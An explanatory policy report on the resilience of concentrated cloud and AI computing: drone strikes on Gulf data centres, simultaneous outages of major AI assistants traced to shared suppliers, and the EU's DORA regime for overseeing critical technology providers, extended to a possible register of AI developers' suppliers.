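Amazon listed SageMaker, which customers use to build and train AI models, among the disrupted services, but has not mentioned any large training run in its public updates. Moving such a run would be quite different from moving a bank's records.

The files would be easy to move. At 100 gigabits per second, the half-trained model in the earlier example would take about 21 minutes to copy. Training text of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at four bytes each, would total 60 terabytes and take another 80 minutes. A developer that sent a copy of the model abroad every four hours would lose at most four hours of work, which would cost $200,000 to redo on 25,000 chips at $2 an hour each.

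Replacing the chips would be much harder. At the same price, keeping an identical cluster idle would cost about $438 million a year. A developer as large as OpenAI, which has far more than 25,000 chips, might instead interrupt less urgent work elsewhere, but it would still need enough suitable chips connected at one site. Spare capacity is also scarce across the industry, according to Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

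Moving work to another site becomes less realistic as sites grow. A one-gigawatt site would have been more than half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. If such a site were lost, its owner could have a saved copy of the model but nowhere to continue training it at the same speed. Finished models are easier to move because developers can run separate copies on smaller groups of chips, though users might face limits until the developer found more machines.

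### Plans for AI data centres in the Gulf

OpenAI was expected to take one gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus in the UAE. By September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The strikes cannot be the whole reason, because OpenAI had not signed in the more than nine months between the campus's announcement in May 2025 and the first attack, but they give any tenant a new reason to hesitate. Amazon says it will replace the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and remains committed to customers in Bahrain.

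The UAE is considering underground data centres. Rock would protect the chips from drones, but the site would still need power lines, network cables and a way to release heat at the surface. In March, cutting the power was enough to stop the first zone.

Commercial property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners and lenders would need separate cover or a government guarantee. Insurers pricing such cover now have an actual loss to consider from the strikes.

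Governments also have to decide how the laws of war apply to a shared cloud. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but this does not show that any of that work took place in the Gulf. Civilian property can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action, but an attacker must still avoid excessive harm to civilians. When an army and a bank rent machines in the same building, outsiders can hardly judge whether either condition is met, because only the provider knows which customers use which machines.

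### Targets and defences

Most of the largest cloud outages of 2026 came from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, according to Haranas. Such faults can affect a much wider area than a drone strike. The Microsoft outage in November hit 74 countries, while the attacks disabled one of AWS's 39 regions and part of another. But Microsoft's customers got their email back within about a day, and customers in Bahrain had been without service for more than five months when Amazon abandoned the recovery. Fixing a bug also usually prevents the same failure from recurring, but an attacker can return, as happened in Bahrain, so rebuilding may make little sense until the fighting stops.

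Damage to three buildings disrupted banking, payments and deliveries, which fits the earlier argument that a supplier becomes a better target as more firms depend on it. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that data centres now rank alongside pipelines as strategic infrastructure. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) quotes the internet company Cloudflare calling the strikes "an unprecedented escalation".

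The counterargument is that a few large sites are cheaper to defend than hundreds of small ones. A government can put air defences around one campus, or help pay to bury it, but cannot do the same for every company's server room. The UAE's interest in underground sites follows this reasoning. But the defence has to succeed almost every time, and a drone can do damage without hitting the building, as happened in Bahrain. If the defence stops nine drones in ten and an attacker sends 20, the chance that none gets through is only about 12%.

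On the evidence so far, concentrating computing in large sites seems to attract attackers more than it helps defenders, at least within range of a hostile state. Stored data can be protected cheaply by keeping a copy on another continent. Large training runs need thousands of chips close together, so the owners of those chips have to rely more on defences and on building in safer countries.

Oversight through the cloud could add slightly to this danger. Biden's 2023 order would have required owners of very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power, and such a list would help an enemy choose targets. Satellites can already find a gigawatt campus, so keeping its location secret would achieve little. It is harder to learn from satellite images which customers and training runs a campus hosts, so an authority that collects this information should protect it.

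## Days on which several AI assistants failed together

The rival assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Grok have sometimes failed on the same day. A shared supplier may have failed, or people who couldn't use one assistant may have switched to another and overloaded it. Assistants also fail often enough for some outages to overlap by chance.

A shared supplier explains most of the trouble on June 12, 2025, when Google Cloud failed, and on November 18, 2025, when the internet company Cloudflare failed. The causes of the September 3, 2026 outages are less clear. Claude and Grok probably failed because of the same supplier, SpaceX, but ChatGPT's failure that morning may have been a coincidence.

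### Blank fields at Google Cloud

Google Cloud uses a system called Service Control to check requests against customers' quotas and other policies. On May 29, 2025, Google added code to it for extra quota checks. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata (2025), engineers released the code region by region, but the new checks never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger them. The code did not handle errors properly and had no feature flag to turn it on gradually.

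At about 10:45 am Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds, according to the report excerpt in Willison (2025). The blank fields triggered a bug in Service Control, which repeatedly crashed and restarted in each region. Google had released the code containing the bug gradually, but the policy that triggered it reached every region almost at once.

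The main disruption lasted three hours. TheNote's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's notice, says that most regions recovered within two hours but that an overloaded database delayed recovery in us-central1. The affected products included Vertex AI, which customers use to build and run AI models.

The outage also reached Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other companies' websites. Many Cloudflare products keep settings and login data in a storage service called Workers KV. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that the service was supposed to run independently at each Cloudflare location but relied on a central store for the master copy. Part of that store was on an outside cloud, which CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* identifies as Google's.

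For two hours and 28 minutes, about 90% of requests to Cloudflare's Workers KV failed. Cloudflare Access, which controls who may enter companies' internal applications, rejected every login that depended on a user's identity. Workers AI, which runs AI models on Cloudflare's machines, could not answer any requests because it gets its routing instructions from Workers KV. A company that had chosen Cloudflare to avoid depending on Google could still have lost access to its AI models because of a fault at Google.

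OpenAI had login problems for about two hours that day. In notices copied in IsDown's *Log in issues* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problems to "multiple external internet providers" but did not name them. Google and Cloudflare are the obvious candidates, though the notices don't prove it.

### Dropping and restoring a second cloud

Cloudflare had recently given up the protection that might have prevented its part of the outage. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Workers KV originally saved every item with two cloud providers at once. When it needed an item that was not stored nearby, it could request it from both and use whichever response arrived first, so the service kept working when one provider was slow or down.

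But keeping the two copies identical was hard. The providers had different limits and failed in different ways, and one of them often returned errors. Early in 2025, Cloudflare moved to a single provider while it developed its own storage. It knew this was riskier but expected it to be temporary. When that provider failed in June, engineers could not simply switch back to the old one, because the supporting infrastructure was gone and the code no longer worked properly.

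Cloudflare then added a second store on its own machines and kept an outside provider as a backup. During testing, some customers' programs could save a new value and immediately read back the old one, so engineers undid part of the change and redesigned it. Cloudflare wants to eventually stop using outside storage. That would protect it from another Google outage but leave it without an outside copy if its own database failed.

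Workers KV survived individual providers' failures when it ran on two clouds and went down when it relied on one, which is some of the most direct evidence that a second cloud helps. But the evidence comes from a single company, which has not published how many outages the second provider prevented. Workers KV also stores very small items, typically a few hundred bytes each, whereas an AI developer would need a second set of expensive chips as well as a second copy of its data.

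### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare failed again five months later, this time because of its own mistake. The company scores visits to customers' websites by how likely they are to come from a bot. The scoring software reads a list of traits, called features, which Cloudflare updates every few minutes. At 11:05 UTC on November 18, engineers changed permissions in the database that produces the list, and duplicate entries began to appear. According to Cloudflare (2025), the software could load up to 200 features and normally used about 60. The new list had more than 200, which crashed the software that handles customers' web traffic.

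On 18 November 2025, websites began showing errors at about 11:20. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06. Independent measurements in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) point to failures on Cloudflare's servers rather than in network connections. ChatGPT was among the services that failed, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025*. Nothing suggests that the machines running ChatGPT's models had a problem. Workers KV also failed because requests to it passed through the same faulty software, so a second copy of the data didn't help.

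Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again because only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad lists alternated. Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time, even though it runs entirely on other companies' machines. Some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both, even with full access to Cloudflare's systems, but the status page had failed by coincidence.

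### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on September 3, 2026

The table takes its start times from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and its other details from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. All times are UTC.

| Service | Start | Recovery | Company's explanation |
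|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. Confirmed problems at all three companies overlapped for at least 34 minutes. Some press reports also listed Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage and its public record showed none.

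Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* that SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as its users. Anthropic is one of those partners. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to rent the entire capacity of a Memphis data centre whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre holds the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, almost a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Losing that much capacity on a weekday morning could well cause errors across several Claude models without shutting down the service completely.

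Neither company has confirmed the connection. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so the fault may have been in something several SpaceX clusters share, such as power or networking. SpaceXAI had not published a root cause when Info-Tech's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* appeared. A shared supplier is still the most likely explanation for the failures of Claude and Grok.

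There is no similar evidence for ChatGPT, since OpenAI is not known to rent machines in Memphis. CircleID reported that the public status pages of Azure, AWS and Cloudflare showed no major incidents that day.

### Overload or coincidence?

ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported that some users suggested people who could not use Claude or Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT by switching to it. This can happen in principle. Suppose an assistant is using 80% of its capacity when a rival with half as many users fails. If 40% of the rival's users switch, the assistant's load rises to 96%. If 60% switch, the load reaches 104% and some requests fail. Companies whose software automatically switches to a second model could make this worse, because their requests would all arrive at once.

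The timing only partly fits the explanation that users switching from other assistants overloaded ChatGPT. ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude, which gave users time to switch. But OpenAI put in a fix for a routing error within 34 minutes, while Claude stayed disrupted for another hour and Grok for almost two. If the extra users had caused the failure, that fix would not have reduced the load. Overload could still explain the later errors, for which OpenAI's public notices give no cause.

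A rough calculation can estimate how likely such overlaps are by chance. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 24 incidents and OpenAI 14, many of them minor, according to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026). If incidents start at random times and at January's rate, there is a less than 1% chance that a Claude incident starts within seven minutes of a given Grok outage, and about a 7% chance that an OpenAI incident starts between Claude's first errors and Grok's recovery.

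The real chances of outages overlapping by coincidence are probably higher, because demand is highest during working hours and engineers make many of their changes then. People are also more likely to remember the days when outages overlap. Even so, coincidence is a poor explanation for Claude and Grok failing together, though it could reasonably explain why ChatGPT failed later that morning.

### AI developers with several clouds

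Claude was not fully available on September 3, even though Anthropic uses several cloud providers. Spreading work did help in March 2026, when a network problem caused errors in two Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) explains that engineers restored normal service by moving work to healthy infrastructure. The incident still continued into the next day, so spare machines elsewhere do not guarantee a quick switch.

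OpenAI had a similar outage on July 23, 2026. During routine maintenance, an infrastructure provider's automated system changed more network equipment than intended and cut traffic into and out of one region. According to OpenAI (2026), its engineers began moving traffic to other regions about an hour later. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then blocked OpenAI's traffic in additional regions. The disruption to ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API lasted six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI plans to run more services in several regions and to automate more of the switching between them.

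Two days later, OpenAI caused another incident itself by changing a routing configuration in a way that stopped an internal service from retrieving user data. OpenAI (2026) reported that logins and conversations failed intermittently in ChatGPT and Codex. Engineers reversed the change, but a bug in the deployment system let it through again 94 minutes later. Using more cloud providers would not have helped, because users would still have had to get through the broken login system.

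Such a shared layer can cause far more downtime than simultaneous cloud failures. Suppose an assistant can run on any of three clouds, each of which has enough chips to serve everyone and is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. All three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. But if everyone has to pass through one login system that is down 0.1% of the time, users would be locked out for almost nine hours a year.

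Using several kinds of machines creates its own problems. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted how difficult it is to run one service on three hardware platforms. But having several suppliers protects a developer from one supplier's decisions. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that the company reserves the right to take back its machines if a customer's AI harms humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

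### Measuring joint downtime

Nobody appears to publish systematic data on how often AI assistants are down together, and existing records can be unreliable. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the September outage to June 3, 2024 and suggests that Azure might have caused it. A second entry, the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), lists Gemini among the confirmed failures.

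Developers publish their own uptime, but each decides what to count. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website over 90 days. If their failures were independent, both would be down at the same time for about three minutes in that period. IsDown's January figures, which include minor incidents, imply more than five hours of overlap in one month by chance alone. A useful measure of shared failure would therefore need one definition of "down" for every service. Haranas, for example, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by Microsoft's November 2026 outage, although their models kept answering questions and only some connectors failed.

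An independent organisation could send every assistant the same simple request each minute, from several countries and through both the website and the programming interface. It could compare how long assistants were down at the same time with how long they would be if they failed independently, allowing for the hour of the week. This would show whether outages are correlated, but not why. To tell whether a shared supplier had failed or users leaving one assistant had overloaded another, researchers would also need to know which data centres each model was using and how much traffic arrived after a rival failed. Developers and their suppliers are unlikely to publish that information voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

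### Lost access and interrupted training

The companies' public accounts of the three days describe people losing access to finished models, and none mentions an interrupted training run. Google reported that machines already running in June 2025 were not directly affected, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*. A training run that already had its chips could therefore have continued, though it might have had trouble saving its progress. Cloudflare's November fault and Microsoft's a year later were in software that a training run hardly uses. The Memphis outage could have stopped training because it affected a computing site, but SpaceXAI has not said what work was running there.

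Losing access to AI assistants is a greater danger to the public than an interrupted training run, which delays the developer and costs it money but usually harms nobody else. Lost access can harm many organisations at once, especially if they rely on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent might cancel a hospital's order for supplies and then stop before placing the replacement. A second agent can take over only if it doesn't depend on the same failed supplier and the hospital has kept a record of what the first one did. A company that used Claude, with Grok as a back-up, would have had trouble with both on September 3.

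Organisations also have to decide what an agent may do when the system that checks its actions goes down. Cloudflare faced a similar choice with its own security products in June 2025. Its Access product blocked people whose identity it could not check, which kept intruders out but also locked out legitimate users. Engineers switched off some checks in Turnstile, which tells human visitors from bots, so that visitors could get through. While those checks were off, an attacker might have been able to reuse a visitor's valid pass.

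An agent that handles payments or medication should probably stop when nobody can check its work. But if thousands of organisations follow that rule and rely on the same checking service, one fault in that service will stop all their agents at once. The organisations would then need staff who can still do the work, or a model on their own machines that can handle the most urgent tasks.

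## The EU's designation of critical technology providers to finance

EU financial supervisors already collect the kind of information about shared suppliers that is missing for AI assistants. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. Three EU authorities use the registers to decide which providers are critical to finance, then oversee those providers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 such providers, including the European cloud subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

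DORA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 17, 2025. It is a clear example of oversight of the cloud itself, since supervisors are not concerned with which AI models a provider's customers train.

### What financial firms put in the registers

A firm's register covers all its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services, such as cloud computing, software and data feeds. The firm must mark the services that support "critical or important functions", such as a bank's payment system. These are roughly the functions whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its ability to obey the law.

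Firms must report to their supervisors on new arrangements at least once a year and hand over the full register on request, according to the legal text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Standard templates also require firms to list the subcontractors behind important services, so that supervisors can trace suppliers beyond the first contract.

The registers go to the three European Supervisory Authorities. The European Banking Authority (EBA) deals with banks, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) with insurers and pension funds, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) with financial markets. The three authorities jointly decide which providers are critical.

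### The criteria

Article 31 of DORA gives the authorities four things to consider:

- how badly a large failure at the provider would affect financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system;
- whether those firms use it for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these into a two-step assessment. The first step is a set of numerical tests, and a provider must pass all of them to reach the second, which is a judgement about how much harm a failure would do.

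The table applies the first step to an invented company that sells an AI model that screens payments for fraud. Suppose the EU has 5,000 banks and 600 of them use the model for a critical or important function.

| What the authorities measure | Minimum | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms in one category, such as banks, that use the provider for critical or important functions | 10% | 600 of 5,000 banks, or 12% |
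| Share of that category's assets held by those firms | 10% | 35% |
| Systemically important banks among its customers | One global bank, three other such banks, or one of these with an importance score above 3,000 | Two global banks |
| Other systemic firms among its customers | One clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds | One clearing house |
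| Share of firms in a category that would struggle to replace it | 10% with no alternative that has enough capacity, or 10% that would find moving "highly difficult" | 550 of 5,000 banks would find moving highly difficult, or 11% |

The company narrowly passes the test. If 51 of the 550 banks decided they could move to a rival without great difficulty, the share would fall to 9.98% and the company would fail, even though banks with more than a third of the sector's assets would still depend on it.

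The result therefore depends on the banks' own estimates, and the regulation doesn't define "highly difficult". During the consultation, some respondents suggested defining it as, for example, a move that takes more than 12 months and costs at least 5% of a firm's technology budget. The final text left the term to judgement. Banks might underestimate the difficulty of moving, because few have tried to leave a large provider quickly.

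Counting firms also makes providers of specialised market services easier to catch than a supplier whose customers are all giant banks. A provider used only by the 20 largest banks would serve 0.4% of the 5,000 in the banking category, so it could not qualify through that category even if those 20 held most of the assets. In a category with only 15 members, such as a small group of clearing houses, two customers would be enough to pass the 10% test on the number of firms.

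Technology companies and their customers mostly worried that too many providers would be designated. The European Commission reported in an explanatory memorandum that the authorities' consultation drew 41 responses, several of which said the 10% thresholds were so low that they would bring in a large number of providers. The first list had 19 providers, which does not look excessive for the EU's financial sector.

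### From assessment to designation

In the second step, the authorities would assess how much the banks' work would suffer if the fraud model stopped. The effect might be small if banks could use older software and manual checks for a day, but it would be greater if they had dismissed the staff who did those checks. The authorities would also consider whether the important customers depend on one another, whether real alternatives exist, and whether the company relies on subcontractors that support important functions elsewhere in finance.

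If the authorities conclude that the company is critical, they notify it, and it has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement. It might argue that 150 of the 600 banks were only testing the model, which would reduce its share to 9%. The authorities can ask for more information before they decide. Oversight starts within a month after they notify the company of its designation, and the company must tell its financial customers that it has been designated, as Advisera's *Article 31* sets out. It also pays annual fees towards the cost of its oversight.

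A designated provider from outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms may no longer use its services. This gives the authorities a company within their jurisdiction to deal with, even if most of the provider's engineers are outside the EU.

A provider can also ask to be designated. It might do so because official oversight could reassure cautious customers. In *A new era* (2025), Google executives Manfra and Brady called the designation of Google Cloud a milestone in its commitment to European finance.

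### The 19 providers

The three authorities published the first list on November 18, 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they compiled it by collecting the registers, assessing providers with supervisors from across the EU, and considering the providers' responses.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names one company from each hyperscaler: Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. The abbreviation stands for "critical ICT third-party service providers". The others can be grouped by their main business:

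| Business | Companies on the list |
|---|---|
| Other software and cloud companies | IBM, Oracle, SAP |
| Consulting and outsourcing | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data-centre buildings | Equinix, InterXion |

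The last two rows show that banks can also share dependencies outside the cloud. Two banks with rival cloud providers may use the same telephone company's cables or connect to their providers through the same building.

Cloudflare is not on the list, which the authorities published on the same day that the company's oversized file took down ChatGPT and many other websites. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DORA* (2025), cited that day's outages as evidence that companies outside the list can also be critical. It suggested that the authorities might reach such companies indirectly, by examining how the 19 listed providers choose and manage their subcontractors.

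The authorities are supposed to update the list every year. In early December 2026, Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) still cited the original 19 providers and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reported that the Treasury had designated nine suppliers under the UK's separate regime by mid-November 2026.

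### Which powers bind the provider

One of the three authorities serves as lead overseer for each designated provider. The role goes to the authority responsible for the customers that together hold the largest share of assets. For a provider used mainly by banks, that would be the EBA.

The lead overseer has binding powers to demand documents and data, question staff, investigate, inspect the provider's premises, and require a report on what the provider has done about earlier recommendations. If the provider does not comply after at least 30 days, Article 35 provides for a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

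For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion a year, or about €274 million a day, the maximum penalty would be €2.74 million a day. Over six months, that would come to about €500 million, or half a percent of its annual turnover. The penalty would be much smaller if it were based only on the turnover of a European subsidiary. It should still be enough to make a company hand over a document, which normally costs much less.

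The lead overseer can recommend changes to security, subcontracting or the way a provider delivers its services, including changes meant to prevent single points of failure. It cannot fine a provider for rejecting a recommendation. For example, it could recommend that Amazon give European customers a permissions system whose control plane does not depend on Virginia. Amazon would have 60 days to say that it intended to comply or to explain why not. If the explanation was poor, the lead overseer could make the refusal public.

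The remaining pressure comes through the provider's customers. Their supervisors tell them about the risks behind the recommendation and expect them to respond, for example by adding a back-up or renegotiating the contract. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a firm to suspend its use of the service or end the contract. Morgan Lewis attributes this power to the European authority that oversees the provider, but Article 42 gives it to the financial firms' supervisors, so an authority that finds a weakness at Amazon can't itself order a German bank to stop using Amazon's service.

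This last resort is hard to use against the providers it was designed for. The authorities designate a company partly because its customers cannot easily replace it. An order that made hundreds of banks leave AWS would cause the simultaneous disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. A narrower order might be credible, such as one that stopped banks from moving additional critical functions to a risky service, or from using one replaceable product. The threat to publicize a provider's refusal is probably more useful, because a cloud provider that wants banks as customers has to look dependable.

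### The limits of a European subsidiary

DORA's overseers may also have trouble reaching the most important systems. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, by Clancy and Pielichata (2026), warned that regulators could have limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

The fault behind the October 2025 outage was in Virginia, but the Amazon company on the EU's list is in Luxembourg. The lead overseer can ask the Luxembourg company for information about American systems that serve European banks. Article 36 allows the overseer to inspect the American site only when it cannot do its job from within the EU, and both the provider and the foreign authorities can refuse.

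Documents would probably be enough in most cases. An inspector walking through a data centre in Virginia would not have noticed that two copies of a program could apply address plans in the wrong order. Test results, design documents and interviews with engineers would be more useful, and the lead overseer can request those from Europe. The greater danger is that the subsidiary's staff do not have this information or do not know what to hand over. Microsoft's headquarters apparently had a similar problem with its Israeli branch in 2025, though in that case the local staff may have known more than headquarters.

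### The first year of oversight

The authorities planned to begin examining the 19 providers in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two per provider, although staff from national authorities also serve on the joint examination teams. The work includes inspections and a yearly risk analysis of each provider. In January 2026, the three authorities signed an agreement with the Bank of England and the UK's other financial regulators to cooperate on providers that both sides oversee.

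The results are hard to judge from outside because the lead overseer's recommendations are normally confidential. Business Quarter's account of a conference on DORA oversight, held in Paris on December 2, 2026, mentions no penalties and no provider named for rejecting a recommendation. The providers may have cooperated, or the examinations may not yet have reached the stage at which a provider could reject a recommendation.

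Oversight did not prevent Microsoft's outage in November 2026, which began almost a year after designation, but this is weak evidence against oversight. Thirty supervisors could not have found a Windows defect that Microsoft had missed in its own laboratories. They could reasonably have asked when Microsoft last tested the bulkheads in its email gateway, or whether it knew how to restart the gateway under full load. If they did not ask such questions in the first year, the outage is a good reason to ask them now.

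Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, told the Paris conference that it was uncertain whether the authorities could make the largest technology companies change, according to the Czech news site První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií* (2026). His concern is fair, since the authorities' recommendations are not binding. But a power to order specific engineering changes would also be risky. Supervisors know the systems far less well than the people who run them, and a mistaken order could affect every customer at once.

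DORA has already produced better data about failures, because financial firms must also report major incidents. The published figures differ a good deal:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 1 in 3 | ICT failures in the EU caused by third parties, in the authorities' first annual report |
| About 1 in 5 | Cyber incidents at euro area banks that originated with third-party providers |
| 60% | Major incidents in France linked directly or indirectly to outside providers |

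Walker (2026) reported the first figure in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. The second comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), and the third from Beau. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since an incident can be linked to a provider that didn't cause it. None of them shows how many firms failed at the same time, which matters most for shared failure. If a hundred banks report the same AWS outage, it should count as one event that affected a hundred banks, but a percentage of incidents doesn't show this.

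The ECB added that no cyber incident had yet become systemic in euro area banking. It also saw a benefit in relying on large providers, which may get early access to the most advanced AI models and can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Small banks that run their own servers might get access to these models later.

### The American approach

American regulators gained access to banks' suppliers much earlier. The Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, lets the federal banking agencies examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The agencies do not have to designate the company first. A bank must notify its regulator of such a contract within 30 days.

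In August 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had used this power in April to visit an Amazon site in Virginia. That same summer, the bank Capital One disclosed that a hacker had stolen data on about 100 million people from its systems on AWS. Two members of Congress then asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of senior regulators, to consider designating the three hyperscalers as systemically important. The council did not designate them.

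Since then, American agencies have mostly worked through the banks. A rule in force since 2022 requires suppliers to tell their bank customers about serious incidents that last, or are likely to last, four hours or more. A 2023 US Treasury report on financial firms' use of the cloud found that providers often gave banks too little information to judge the risks. It also raised market concentration as a concern, but imposed no new requirements. More recently, American and European regulators have been questioning banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026).

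The American power is stronger in some ways, since regulators can directly examine the work a provider does for a bank, and some of the most important cloud systems are on American soil. European regulators have less access to the machines. But the American power covers only services to banks, not a cloud provider's work for insurers or stockbrokers, and the 30-day notices are filed separately with different agencies rather than in a common register. American regulators may therefore find it harder than their European counterparts, who have better records of providers' customers, to tell how many financial firms would stop working if Amazon did.

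### How well the registers show shared dependence

The registers improve on market shares because they connect a provider to a particular firm and function. A supervisor can see how many banks use AWS for payments, not just how much revenue AWS earns from banks.

Subcontractors make the largest difference. Suppose 20% of banks contract directly with a certain cloud provider, and each bank has five important software suppliers, each with a 30% chance of running on that provider. If the suppliers chose independently, the chance that none of a bank's five uses the provider would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about 83% of banks would depend on it through at least one supplier. Including banks with direct contracts would bring the total to about 87%, more than four times the share with direct contracts alone.

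The registers show these links only if each supplier tells its customers whom it uses. A bank with little bargaining power may get an incomplete answer. Respondents to the authorities' consultation warned that data on how firms' technology is interconnected would be very hard to get. In November 2026 the ECB was still recommending that authorities map supply chains to find common exposures and single points of failure, which suggests they did not yet have a complete map.

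Even a complete list of companies would leave out much of what caused the recent outages. It would show that a Frankfurt bank uses AWS in Germany, but probably not that the bank's recovery plan depends on creating an address record in Virginia. Listing the banks that use Exchange Online would not reveal that the bulkheads meant to contain failures within the service were broken. The lead overseer has to get these details from the provider. The registers are more useful for choosing which providers to question and for finding the affected firms quickly after a failure.

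They also cover only technology. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes the separate guidelines that the EBA issued in September 2026 for other outside services. A yearly collection can also go out of date. Anthropic added several large suppliers within a few months in 2026, and a bank may change its AI model even faster.

### AI developers as critical providers

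Officials at the Paris conference expected specialised AI developers to meet the designation criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the three authorities' joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, but there is no timetable.

Counting an AI developer's customers will be difficult. A bank may use Claude through Amazon, or an OpenAI model inside another company's software, and its direct contract would name Amazon or the software company. Unless the register also names the developer, even a widely used model could appear to fall below the 10% threshold. The delegated regulation allows the authorities to assess and designate subcontractors, but to do so they need to know which developers' models financial firms are using.

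Designation would make an AI developer answer questions about how it keeps its service running for banks. It would not give the lead overseer a general mandate to check whether the developer's models are dangerous, and it would cover training runs only if they affected the services that financial firms use.

### A register of AI developers' suppliers

DORA's method could be applied to frontier AI developers, who would file registers of the suppliers they depend on. This is an extrapolation from DORA, not an official proposal. The table gives a judgement of what such a register could show if developers listed their contracts, the sites they use, the purpose of each and the main subcontractors.

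| Question | Would the register answer it? |
|---|---|
| From which companies does a developer rent computing power? | Yes |
| Do two developers depend on the same site or supplier? | Yes, if they list sites and subcontractors |
| Would losing a supplier stop training, user access or logins? | Roughly |
| How soon could a supplier end the contract? | Yes |
| How quickly could the work move elsewhere? | Only the developer's estimate |
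| Do several suppliers run the same faulty software? | Probably not |
| How large is a particular training run, and what is it for? | No |
| What does a developer do on its own machines? | Only if the rules treat its own data centres as suppliers |

The register would have been useful before September 3, 2026, when Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other. A supervisor could have seen that both depended on SpaceX's data centres and warned a hospital or bank that planned to use one as a back-up for the other. The register would not have shown whether the clusters shared a power supply or a network connection, so someone would have had to ask SpaceX.

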